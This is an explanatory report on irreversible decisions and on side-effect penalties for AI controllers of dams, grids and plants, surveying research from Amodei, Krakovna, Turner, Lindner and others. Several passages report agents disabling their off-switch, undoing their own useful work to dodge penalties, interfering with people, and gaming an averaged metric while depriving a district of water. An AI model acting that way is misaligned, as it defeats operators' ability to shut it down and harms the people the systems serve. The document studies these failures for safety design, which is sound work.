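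There is also a case for going live in steps. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) studies a project in which investing more speeds up learning about the project's value. Under certain conditions, the best strategy is to invest gradually. Gans's reversible case favours full use at once, but it assumes that stopping is free and that harm ends when use ends. Few changes to a water or power system satisfy both assumptions.

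### Delay can be irreversible too

The main objection to waiting is that it also has irreversible effects. Families who go without electricity this year can't get that year back, old equipment may fail before its replacement arrives, and carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air for centuries. Suppose the utility's old equipment has a 10% chance of failing during the pilot, with a loss of 200. Delay then adds an average loss of 20. The value of the perfect pilot falls from 60 to 40, which is still better than committing now, but the value of the imperfect one falls from 42 to 22, which is not.

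Two studies of power systems show how much delay can matter. *Optimal power expansion planning under uncertainty in sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) models investment in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe from 2025 to 2050, with uncertain demand and river flows. Being able to revise later investments was worth far more than the further gain from perfect foresight. The monetary value of this flexibility depended heavily on the price put on unserved demand, which a planner also needs to know to judge a delay. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) uses a synthetic grid modelled on Texas's. When gas plants took four years to build instead of three, the best plan shifted towards wind and more transmission lines, so waiting can change which options are left as well as when they arrive.

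Climate economists have studied opposing irreversibilities most closely. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) explains that people may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less now on pollution controls that could turn out to be a waste. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which the pollution never goes away. In that model, faster learning means that society should emit less today if the cost of cutting emissions is recoverable, but it could justify emitting either more or less if part of that cost is unrecoverable.

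Pindyck calls the lasting damage that early action prevents a "sunk benefit", the counterpart of a sunk cost. His simplest model shows how strongly a sunk cost can favour waiting. Without uncertainty, society should act once the damage from an extra unit of emissions equals the cost of preventing it. Uncertainty multiplies this threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how the cost of damage changes over time. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in that cost and annual volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the threshold doubles. At 10% volatility, the threshold rises by about 40%.

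Economists disagree about how far the general theory settles the matter. Some had argued that the prospect of better information is a reason to cut emissions more today. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming fails the standard mathematical conditions for that conclusion, and derived a different condition. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, answered this kind of criticism by pointing out that several such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model can fail them and still favour flexibility. They consider the real exceptions rare and probably unimportant in practice. Even if they are right, a planner who faces two irreversible risks still has to work out which is larger.

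Whether to wait often depends on how fast useful evidence will arrive compared with how fast the risk is growing. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. It adds that studies with realistic climate assumptions usually favour acting early. Similarly, if a pilot of a new grid controller needs two years to produce useful evidence and the region faces power cuts next winter, the case for waiting is weak.

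An early commitment can be temporary. In the climate model of *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a temporary carbon tax may do better than a permanent one because it keeps more flexibility. A utility could similarly give an AI controller authority that expires after six months unless someone renews it.

### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer should first ask what the next stage will reveal. The proposer should list the types of failure that the stage could expose and estimate what share of each it would catch. A pilot during a wet year provides little evidence about drought, and rare faults may not appear in any practical trial. The reviewer should also check that the lessons will apply at full scale, since a plant may have enough spare capacity to back up one treatment line but not all of them.

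The next question is how likely the pilot's result is to change the decision. The easiest check is to have the proposer write down beforehand which results would stop the project. If none would, the pilot in the example is worth 15, the 25 from committing minus the cost of a trial that nobody will act on. Stopping the project can also become impractical gradually, for instance if staff who know the old system leave during the pilot.

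The choice between waiting and committing can be biased when the people making it don't bear all the consequences. Suppose the utility receives the whole gain of 100 but bears only 50 of the possible loss, while its customers bear the rest. For the utility, committing now is worth 55 and the imperfect pilot 54, so it would skip the pilot, even though the pilot is worth 17 more than immediate commitment when everyone's gains and losses are counted. If managers get the blame for a failed controller but customers pay for an ageing plant, the managers will tend to wait too long. A reviewer should therefore ask for the costs and benefits to each group, as well as the total.

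These calculations are only as reliable as their estimates. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In the utility's case, if the possible loss is 300 instead of 150, the value of committing now falls by 45, from 25 to −20. That drop is as large as the whole value of the perfect pilot, so the reviewer should check the loss estimate before debating how long the pilot should run.

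## How to write a side-effect penalty into the objective

Suppose an AI controller runs a reservoir that supplies a city's drinking water, but earns reward only for the hydroelectricity it generates. If emptying the reservoir before a dry summer brings slightly more reward than keeping it half full, the controller will learn to empty it, because its objective gives no weight to the water supply or anything else besides electricity.

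*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage a wall or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. One of the paper's suggestions is a general impact penalty, which would lead the agent to prefer ways of doing its task that disturb little else. Unlike an interlock, this penalty does not block any action, so a large enough task reward outweighs it.

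### The general form

Most proposals fit a formula that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use to compare them:

reward = R_task(s) − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and λ (lambda) is a non-negative number that sets the penalty's strength. The designer must choose b, d and λ.

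The result also depends on how the designer describes the state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. In a waterworks, a penalty on changes in the angle of a pump's shaft would apply to every running pump, while a penalty on changes in the shaft's speed would not.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which for a reservoir would be the water level on the controller's first day. Rain and evaporation move the level whatever the controller does, so this baseline penalises the controller for changes caused by the weather and gives it a reason to counteract them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call this behaviour interference. In their example, a robot in a conveyor-belt restaurant takes a dish of sushi off the belt to stop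 a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the reason to interfere but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a robot earns reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot the vase would be broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty. A flood controller with the same baseline could earn its reward for holding back a flood, then release the water onto the same fields.

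*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for an action only once, when it acts, so it gains nothing by undoing its work later. But a one-step comparison can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate the results of acting and of doing nothing, with no further action in either case, and compare them over time. For a dam, the simulation would have to run until the released water reached the towns downstream.

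Even then, the stepwise baseline has a gap. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, but closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty, so it leaves the door open. The same would hold for a controller that opens a dam gate too far. If the deviation measure counts every change, the controller would even be penalized again for closing the gate, since doing nothing would leave it open. This is a serious defect in a system whose safety depends on undoing mistakes quickly.

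| Baseline | What a reservoir controller compares the present with | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The level on its first day | Resist changes that nature or other people cause |
| Inaction | The level if it had never acted | Undo the good it has done |
| Stepwise inaction | The level if it had skipped its latest action | Leave its own mistakes uncorrected |

Researchers have not settled which baseline to use. Krakovna's group favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018 and the inaction baseline in 2020. Their later paper proposes preventing harmful offsetting by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that the agent would lose reward if it broke the rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may be large enough to outweigh other harm, that it gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and that many tasks never reach a finished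 state. Water supply and power generation are such tasks.

Both inaction baselines also require a prediction of what would have happened if the agent had not acted, and they work best where doing nothing is harmless, which it often isn't in a running plant. Chance events make the prediction harder. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same chance events should apply with and without the agent's action, so that the agent is penalized only for its own effects, but they do not know how to arrange this outside a simulator. Reservoir engineers can apply last month's recorded rain to both cases afterwards, but a controller choosing how much water to release today has only a forecast.

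### Relative reachability

An early measure of deviation was whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. This penalizes every irreversible action equally, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how many states the agent has made unreachable and how much harder the rest have become to reach.

The calculation starts with the reachability of a state y from a state x:

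R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, a state five steps away has 0.59, and an unreachable state has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with the baseline:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

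|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state y. If an action moves a state from two steps away to five, that state adds 0.22 to the sum. If the action makes it unreachable, it adds 0.81. States that become easier to reach add nothing.

With γ below 1, the measure penalises a slow recovery more than a fast one. With γ = 1, it penalises only permanent losses, so draining a reservoir that is certain to refill in two years would incur no penalty.

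The formula gives all states equal weight, even ones nobody wants, so an action that permanently rules out an explosion would count as a loss. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback. They also acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical beyond small simulated worlds, because it requires computing reachability between every pair of states. A plant with 20 valves, each with 10 positions, has 10²⁰ combinations of valve settings, excluding temperatures and pressures.

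### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent learns a value function Qᵢ for each, on the assumption that after its next action it would pursue only that goal. At each step, the method compares these values with the ones that would follow from doing nothing, written ∅:

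penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The agent does not need to know the goal its designers really care about. A robot that breaks a machine in a factory makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including that one. If different goals tend to become easier or harder to achieve together, protecting the ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will often protect the ability to pursue the designers' goal too.

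The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. An agent that prevents people from switching it off keeps its ability to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from disabling the switch. Counting gains adds a large penalty for disabling the switch, but it also penalises improvements that people would welcome.

The penalty is directly linked to reversibility. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) proved that if an agent can with certainty get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the values of those states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100. A change that takes 5 steps to undo can then alter a value by at most 4.9, while one that takes 200 steps can alter it by up to 87. The bound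 grows with t_undo, the undo time in the test for reversibility, but doesn't account for the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

### A reservoir with three auxiliary goals

Suppose the hydroelectric controller can hold its water, make a small release or make a large one. Its designers choose three auxiliary goals: supplying the city, keeping space free for floods and maintaining the river's flow. Each attainable value below is the best score a controller could achieve from then on if it pursued that goal alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, the penalty is the mean absolute change in these values, with no further scaling.

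| Action | City supply | Flood space | River flow | Mean absolute change | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Small release | 58 | 43 | 52 | (2 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2.33 | 6 |
| Large release | 30 | 60 | 35 | (30 + 20 + 15)/3 = 21.67 | 20 |

With λ = 1, the small release scores 6 − 2.33 = 3.67 and the large one scores 20 − 21.67 = −1.67, so the controller makes the small release. The large release beats the small one when 20 − 21.67λ > 6 − 2.33λ, which means λ is below about 0.72. The small release beats holding the water when 6 − 2.33λ > 0, so the controller holds the water if λ is above about 2.57.

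A common way to set λ is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful, but this can fail without warning. A designer who starts at λ = 5 sees the controller hold, divides λ by ten, and gets the large release at 0.5. Lindner and colleagues warn of such jumps from inaction to unsafe behaviour, and the designer of a real plant would not know the safe range in advance. A value of λ also cannot be copied from one project to another. Under the scaled formula of Turner and colleagues, for example, the same two thresholds become about 36 and 129.

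Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. Lindner and colleagues add that it can represent the penalty for exceeding a limit on impact, which is closer to how engineers usually write safety requirements. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use a program to adjust λ during operation to meet a target failure rate.

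The decision also depends on whether the penalty counts gains as well as losses. If it counted only losses, the small release would have a penalty of 0.67 and the large one 15. The controller would then make the large release for λ up to about 0.98 and the small one for λ between that and 9, a much wider range of useful settings. Operators want extra flood space before a storm, but the standard penalty counts those 20 points as damage.

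Estimation errors matter most for mild actions. If each value for the small release could be wrong by 3 points, its estimated mean change could be as high as 5.33 instead of 2.33, and the controller would stop choosing that release at λ = 1.13. An error of that size hardly affects the large release. A noisy penalty can therefore push an agent towards doing nothing even when a mild action is best.

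The penalty also covers only what affects the chosen goals. Cold water from the bottom of the dam could kill fish downstream without changing any of the three values, so the penalty would be zero. Lindner and colleagues give a related example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because the measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. People have to supply that distinction by choosing the auxiliary goals carefully or by teaching the agent. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper on robot learning, the robot asks people about side effects and picks the form of feedback from which it expects to learn most.

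### The future-task method

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive an impact measure from a simple reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The method gives the agent a bonus for leaving future tasks achievable. In a world without chance, the bonus is:

bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′)

Each future task i is to reach some goal state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. The agent would need nᵢ steps to reach the goal state from its current state, and an imaginary reference agent that had followed the baseline policy would need nᵢ′. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, and β plays the role of λ.

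Taking the larger of the two step counts prevents interference. With γ = 0.9, if the reference agent needs two steps and the real agent needs five, the task contributes 0.59. If the real agent needed only one step, the task would contribute 0.81, the same as if it needed two, so the real agent gains nothing by making tasks easier than they would have been. Without the reference agent, the real agent would earn a bonus for taking the customer's sushi, because future tasks that involve the sushi would remain possible.

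Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method gives the agent no incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where it creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The loss of reachability for a task is γ^n′ − min(γ^n, γ^n′). The agent can't change n′, so reducing this loss is the same as increasing the bonus. The advance is mainly the justification and a set of tasks that designers can sample from instead of calculating every one.

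### Gridworld tests, 2018 to 2020

The early tests used gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baseline and measure in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third, where the shortest path to the goal pushes a box irretrievably into a corner. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. Agents penalized only for losing the ability to return to the baseline failed the box test with every baseline. Agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation passed it, but they took the sushi with the starting-state baseline, and most versions put the vase back on the belt with the inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, agents trained with either measure passed all three tests.

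For each test, the researchers chose the penalty strength that scored best on a hidden measure of safe performance, so the results overstate how well the methods work. An engineer who had such a measure could put it in the reward instead of using a side-effect penalty.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, including one where the agent could disable an off-switch. With 30 random auxiliary goals and a perfect model of the world for planning ahead, their agent passed all five tests. A version without a model disabled the switch, because a one-step comparison captures little of the effect. With their discount factor γ of 0.996, avoiding shutdown brought a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would have given 250. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and offsetting tests, but it was tested with an inaction baseline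 and a penalty only on losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five with the same design choices as attainable utility preservation. As few as five random goals were enough in the world they examined most closely.

The 2020 tests of the future-task method added puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls. This table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

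| Addition to the task reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

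The bonus for returning to the start failed wherever the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin, because once the agent had lost the bonus, further damage carried no penalty. The exact future-task method worked well but could not handle even three boxes, and the neural network that could handle them left about a third of the side effects. Here Krakovna and colleagues set the strength more realistically, at the highest value that still let the agent do its task.

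### SafeLife, 2020

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced SafeLife, a set of test games built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. A small disturbance can spread across the board. According to the paper, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

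Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took up that challenge a year later. Their agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the reward did not depend on green patterns elsewhere on the board. The side-effect score measured how far those patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. In the standard set-up, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network trained on the agent's observations learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent 1 million steps learning the auxiliary value function, then 3.9 million learning its task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

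| Task | Side effects compared with the same learner without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The last task is the most relevant to infrastructure, because its environment changes even when the agent does nothing. In that task, a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state usually left the agent with no reward. On two of the three static tasks, the simpler penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation, but the agent earned less reward.

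The gains were sensitive to the settings. At a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at the higher values tested it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than one, which Turner and colleagues could not explain. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the same levels used for training. In a separate experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels but stayed below those of the unpenalised learner.

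### Tests since 2020

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested relative reachability, attainable utility preservation or the future-task method on a power grid, a water system or a chemical plant, even in simulation. The newer work is mostly on gridworlds and language models.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a gridworld where an agent can smash water vats to shorten its route. A penalty based on random imagined rewards raised the share of surviving vats from 4% to over 99% in the simplest version. In another version, a person was trapped in the vat on the agent's path. The agent freed the person by accident in 99% of episodes without the penalty, but in only 0.3% with it. Adding a separate reward for the person's welfare restored the rescues. A penalty could similarly suppress an emergency release from a dam,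 which is a drastic action that prevents something worse, unless the task reward covers the emergency.

Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language models when evaluating agents rather than training them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Overman and Bayati are among those who have tried a penalty. They replaced the auxiliary value functions with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. In software repair and text-based games, violation rates came close to the chosen targets. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalised agents for doing each other favours that harmed an absent team. In cases designed to tempt the agents, the share of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. Favours granted overall also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from the agents doing less.

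The closest work on physical control penalises specific kinds of harm by robots. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds a damage model to two simulators of household robots, with 32 tasks. Every object starts with a health score of 100. At each step, heat damage equals a rate multiplied by the number of degrees above the object's limit, and similar rules cover force and liquid. Training with this signal reduced damage, and some of the resulting policies also behaved more safely on a real robot. An engineer could write similar rules for a pump or a catalyst whose limits are known. These rules would protect only the equipment they were written for, a limitation that general impact penalties were meant to overcome.

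A penalty also has no effect until the agent has learned from it. *MoDem-V2* (2023), a study of robot manipulation, tried penalising high torque at strengths spanning three orders of magnitude. In simulation, this sometimes reduced torque late in training, but it didn't prevent a large spike when the robot began learning from its own actions, and the number of safety violations hardly changed. On the hardest task, the penalty stopped the robot from learning at all. An agent that will control a plant should therefore learn its penalty in a simulator, and engineers need hard limits on its actions when it first controls the real plant.

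## Where side-effect penalties fail in systems that cannot be left alone

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot or a gridworld agent, but it can cause harm in a dam, chemical reactor or power grid, because water keeps arriving, reactions keep giving off heat and customers keep switching things on whatever the controller does.

Impact penalties rest on five assumptions: doing nothing is harmless, the agent can predict the consequences of its actions, a manageable set of auxiliary goals covers what people care about, effects appear soon, and only one agent is acting. Most of these assumptions do not hold for infrastructure, but engineers can compensate for some of the resulting problems.

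### Doing nothing is rarely harmless

Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if the agent driving it does nothing. They say that choosing a safe baseline for continuous control is an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties are fit for such tasks.

In simulations, a power grid can fail within a day if its controller does nothing. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test grid with 118 substations, 186 lines and the mostly renewable electricity supply expected in 2050. A line disconnects if its load stays above capacity for three consecutive five-minute steps. A program that never changed the network typically lasted 229 steps, or about 19 hours of a simulated week, before the grid failed. Programs that rearranged connections when lines came close to overloading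 typically lasted 1,000 steps or more. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the do-nothing program came last in every environment. The test grids are deliberately difficult, so a real grid would probably last longer.

Grid researchers use inaction as the baseline a controller should beat. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program that does nothing scores 0 in the field's main competition, and a higher score is a simple check that a controller has learned something. An impact penalty with the same baseline would count the blackout caused by doing nothing as zero impact.

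"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for a physical device. A valve could stay where it is, spring to its unpowered position, or be handed over to a human operator. If a chlorine pump keeps its speed while the water flow doubles, the dose halves. A cooling valve that springs open when the power fails is safe only because an engineer designed it that way. In climate cooling, the meaning changes over time. Doing nothing before the first aerosol release leaves the climate on its existing course, but stopping after years of cooling would cause sudden warming.

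### A reservoir in flood

Suppose the hydroelectric reservoir from the previous section is nearly full and a storm has hit the hills upstream. If the controller holds the gates shut, water will flow over the dam and wash part of it away. If it opens the spillway, the dam will survive. The table uses the same three auxiliary goals as before, with values from a simulation long enough to include the overtopping.

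| Action | City supply | Flood space | River flow | Mean change, counting gains and losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 12 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the spillway | 57 | 42 | 39 | (45 + 36 + 24)/3 = 35 | 0 |

A symmetric penalty, which counts gains as well as losses, is 35 for saving the dam and zero for letting it fail. If saving the dam is worth 28 to the controller in future electricity, the controller will open the spillway only if 28 − 35λ > 0, so λ must be below 0.8. On the ordinary day in the previous section, λ had to be between about 0.72 and 2.57 for the controller to choose the small release. A designer who settled on λ = 1 after months of normal weather would therefore have a controller that lets the dam overtop.

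If the penalty counts only losses, the controller incurs no penalty for opening the spillway, and it does so to protect electricity generation. But it also incurs no penalty for keeping the spillway closed, because the penalty excludes anything that would also happen under the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. If the reservoir controller plans only a day ahead, saving the dam may bring it no reward, while spilling water loses some electricity. It then keeps the spillway closed under either penalty.

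Krakovna and colleagues accept this consequence in their 2020 paper. They intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent did not cause it. That is reasonable for a shopping robot, but a flood controller exists to prevent the default outcome, so its designers have to account for flooding in the task reward.

Counting only losses also removes a safeguard against agents that resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues tested a loss-only version of attainable utility preservation that otherwise matched the full method, and it passed four of their five tests but failed the one with the off-switch. In 2018, Krakovna's group found that, with the inaction baseline, agents using loss-only versions of either relative reachability or attainable utility preservation disabled the switch, while agents using symmetric versions did not. Infrastructure operators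 can accept this weakness more easily than most, because engineers can wire the off-switch so that the AI's software cannot reach it. They would still need another way to restrain a controller that builds up more control than its task requires, such as one that holds back water that operators want to use elsewhere.

### Predicting the consequences

To compare acting with not acting, the agent has to predict the results of both. In their 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, but a perfect model isn't possible for any plant.

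Power grids come closest to having the model that a side-effect penalty needs, because engineers understand the physics of power flow well. The programs that Hassouna and colleagues tested used forecasts of demand and generation to simulate a switching action before carrying it out, but only one five-minute step ahead. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* points out that trying every possible action this way takes a lot of computing and misses actions whose benefits come later. Simulating three hours ahead for every action would take 36 times as many calculations. The model also has to include the equipment that causes the harm. In the Iberian blackout, some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and a model built from the rules would not have predicted that.

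Models of treatment and chemical plants are often weaker, as the short-lived simulations of the Drayton Valley filtration plant showed.

The climate poses a further problem because weather is chaotic, so tiny differences grow until possible futures no longer resemble each other. If a controller releases slightly more aerosol today, the weather on a given day next year will be different, though not necessarily better or worse. A penalty on every difference would therefore be large for every action. With a high λ the controller would never act, and lowering λ enough to let it act would make the penalty too weak to deter serious harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that better prediction makes this problem worse because the agent foresees more of the differences.

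They suggest comparing probabilities instead of single futures. A controller could simulate 100 possible futures with the extra aerosol and 100 without, and incur a penalty only if droughts, for example, were more common with the aerosol. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned this idea into a working penalty. The approach would suit climate research, where scientists already compare averages over many model runs.

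### Choosing goals and describing the state

Random auxiliary goals worked in small gridworlds but are unlikely to work as well in a large network. The test grid of Hassouna and colleagues has 4,295 readings at every step, including power flows, voltages and maintenance schedules. A random goal would mostly reward combinations of readings that nobody cares about. An engineer could instead choose goals such as keeping every line below its limit and holding enough reserve to survive the loss of the largest generator. These goals are manageable, but they cover only harms someone has already thought of.

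Relative reachability also ignores what is lost in getting back to an earlier state. It counts the steps, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a short route back may involve a large loss of reward. A grid controller can often bring an overloaded line back within its limit in minutes by cutting power to a few towns, so the measure would count that overload as easy to reverse.

The penalty also depends on how the state is described. Lindner and colleagues discuss the advice to leave out very fine detail so that the agent does not respond to irrelevant changes. In a city's water network, listing every valve position would make routine adjustments look like major impacts. But if the state contains only the city's average pressure, a controller could leave one hilltop district without water, raise the pressure elsewhere to keep the average unchanged, and incur no penalty. Recording the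 lowest pressure in each district would solve this problem, if the designer thought of it. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system may learn its own description of the world, in which case the designer no longer controls the level of detail.

### Late effects, and effects worth undoing

The usual way to catch delayed harm is to simulate what happens if the agent acts once and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that this leaves out the actions that should follow. An agent considering a jump, for example, cannot plan its landing. Similarly, a dam controller may want to open a gate for two hours and then close it. In the simulation, the gate stays open until the reservoir drains, so an ordinary release looks like a disaster.

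Lindner and colleagues propose letting the agent's own policy continue in the simulation. The controller would then predict that it would close the gate on time. But unless the simulation included faults such as a stuck gate, the penalty would be low even if the gate had a serious chance of sticking.

Some harm takes longer to appear than any practical simulation can cover. If a waterworks reduces its dose of corrosion inhibitor, the protective layer inside old lead pipes may break down over months. Even if the agent can predict this harm, discounting reduces its weight in the agent's decisions. With one decision a day and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, harm a year away gets less than 3% of the weight of the same harm today.

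Good control often involves undoing earlier actions. In the simulations of Hassouna and colleagues, the programs restored the grid's standard layout whenever this would not load any line above 80% of its capacity, because earlier research had found that restoring it improved performance. Under a stepwise baseline with a symmetric penalty, every restoring step could count as a new impact. Under an inaction baseline, restoring the layout could reduce the penalty, but so could letting a line the agent had rescued overload again, because it would have overloaded without the agent.

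Lindner and colleagues suggest separating these cases with a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. The agent should be free to undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as the switching, but not the task's results, such as the relief of the overloaded line. So far the idea works only for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. They leave tasks that never end, such as keeping a grid stable, as an open problem.

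### Other people and other controllers

A penalty can also give a controller a reason to interfere with the people around it. Krakovna and colleagues gave a precise test for this in 2020. If an agent with no task reward could still gain by departing from its baseline policy, the penalty itself creates an incentive to interfere. Suppose a maintenance crew drains a water tank to inspect it. A controller with the starting state as its baseline would have a reason to refill the tank, perhaps with people inside, even if it earned no reward for supplying water. Inaction baselines remove that reason, but only if the agent's model correctly predicts that the crew would have drained the tank anyway.

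Several controllers can also cause harm together through actions that are harmless separately. Suppose a grid has 15 kV of voltage to spare, and two controllers each switch off a device that was holding the voltage down by 8 kV. Either action alone is safe, but together they exceed the margin by 1 kV. Neither controller is penalized if its penalty is calculated as though the other will do nothing, but both are held fully responsible for the same harm if the calculation takes the other's action as given.

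*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) proposes a way to divide responsibility for side effects among agents. The method starts from a joint penalty, estimates each agent's share by considering what would have happened if that agent had behaved differently, and trains each agent on its own penalty. This suits a team of warehouse robots with one owner. On a power grid, however, competing companies own the generators, protective relays follow fixed rules, and human operators do not learn from a reward function, so most contributors to the harm would never receive their share of the penalty.

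### The fallback controller as the baseline

Many plants already have a fallback controller, which is a better baseline than doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggested that the baseline for the winding road could be to follow the road. In the flooded reservoir, suppose the fallback is a fixed rule that opens the spillway when the water reaches a certain level. Against this baseline, opening the spillway has a penalty of zero and holding has a penalty of 35, so the penalty favours saving the dam. This baseline also helps with delayed effects, because the simulation can hand control to the fallback after the AI's action, and the fallback will close the gate when the level drops.

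This works only if the fallback is safe. Overman and Bayati let the designer name a baseline action for each state, and their program raises λ after failures until the agent always chooses that action. Their guarantee on the failure rate holds only if repeated baseline actions keep failures low. If the baseline for a dam is to hold back water, a near-disaster would raise λ and make the controller more likely to hold back water in the next flood.

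If a side-effect penalty uses a safe fallback policy as its baseline, it inherits that policy's faults. In April 2025, Spanish grid operators followed an agreed protocol when they reconnected lines and disconnected shunt reactors. A penalty with that protocol as its baseline would have allowed those actions at no penalty and penalized a controller that kept more reactors connected.

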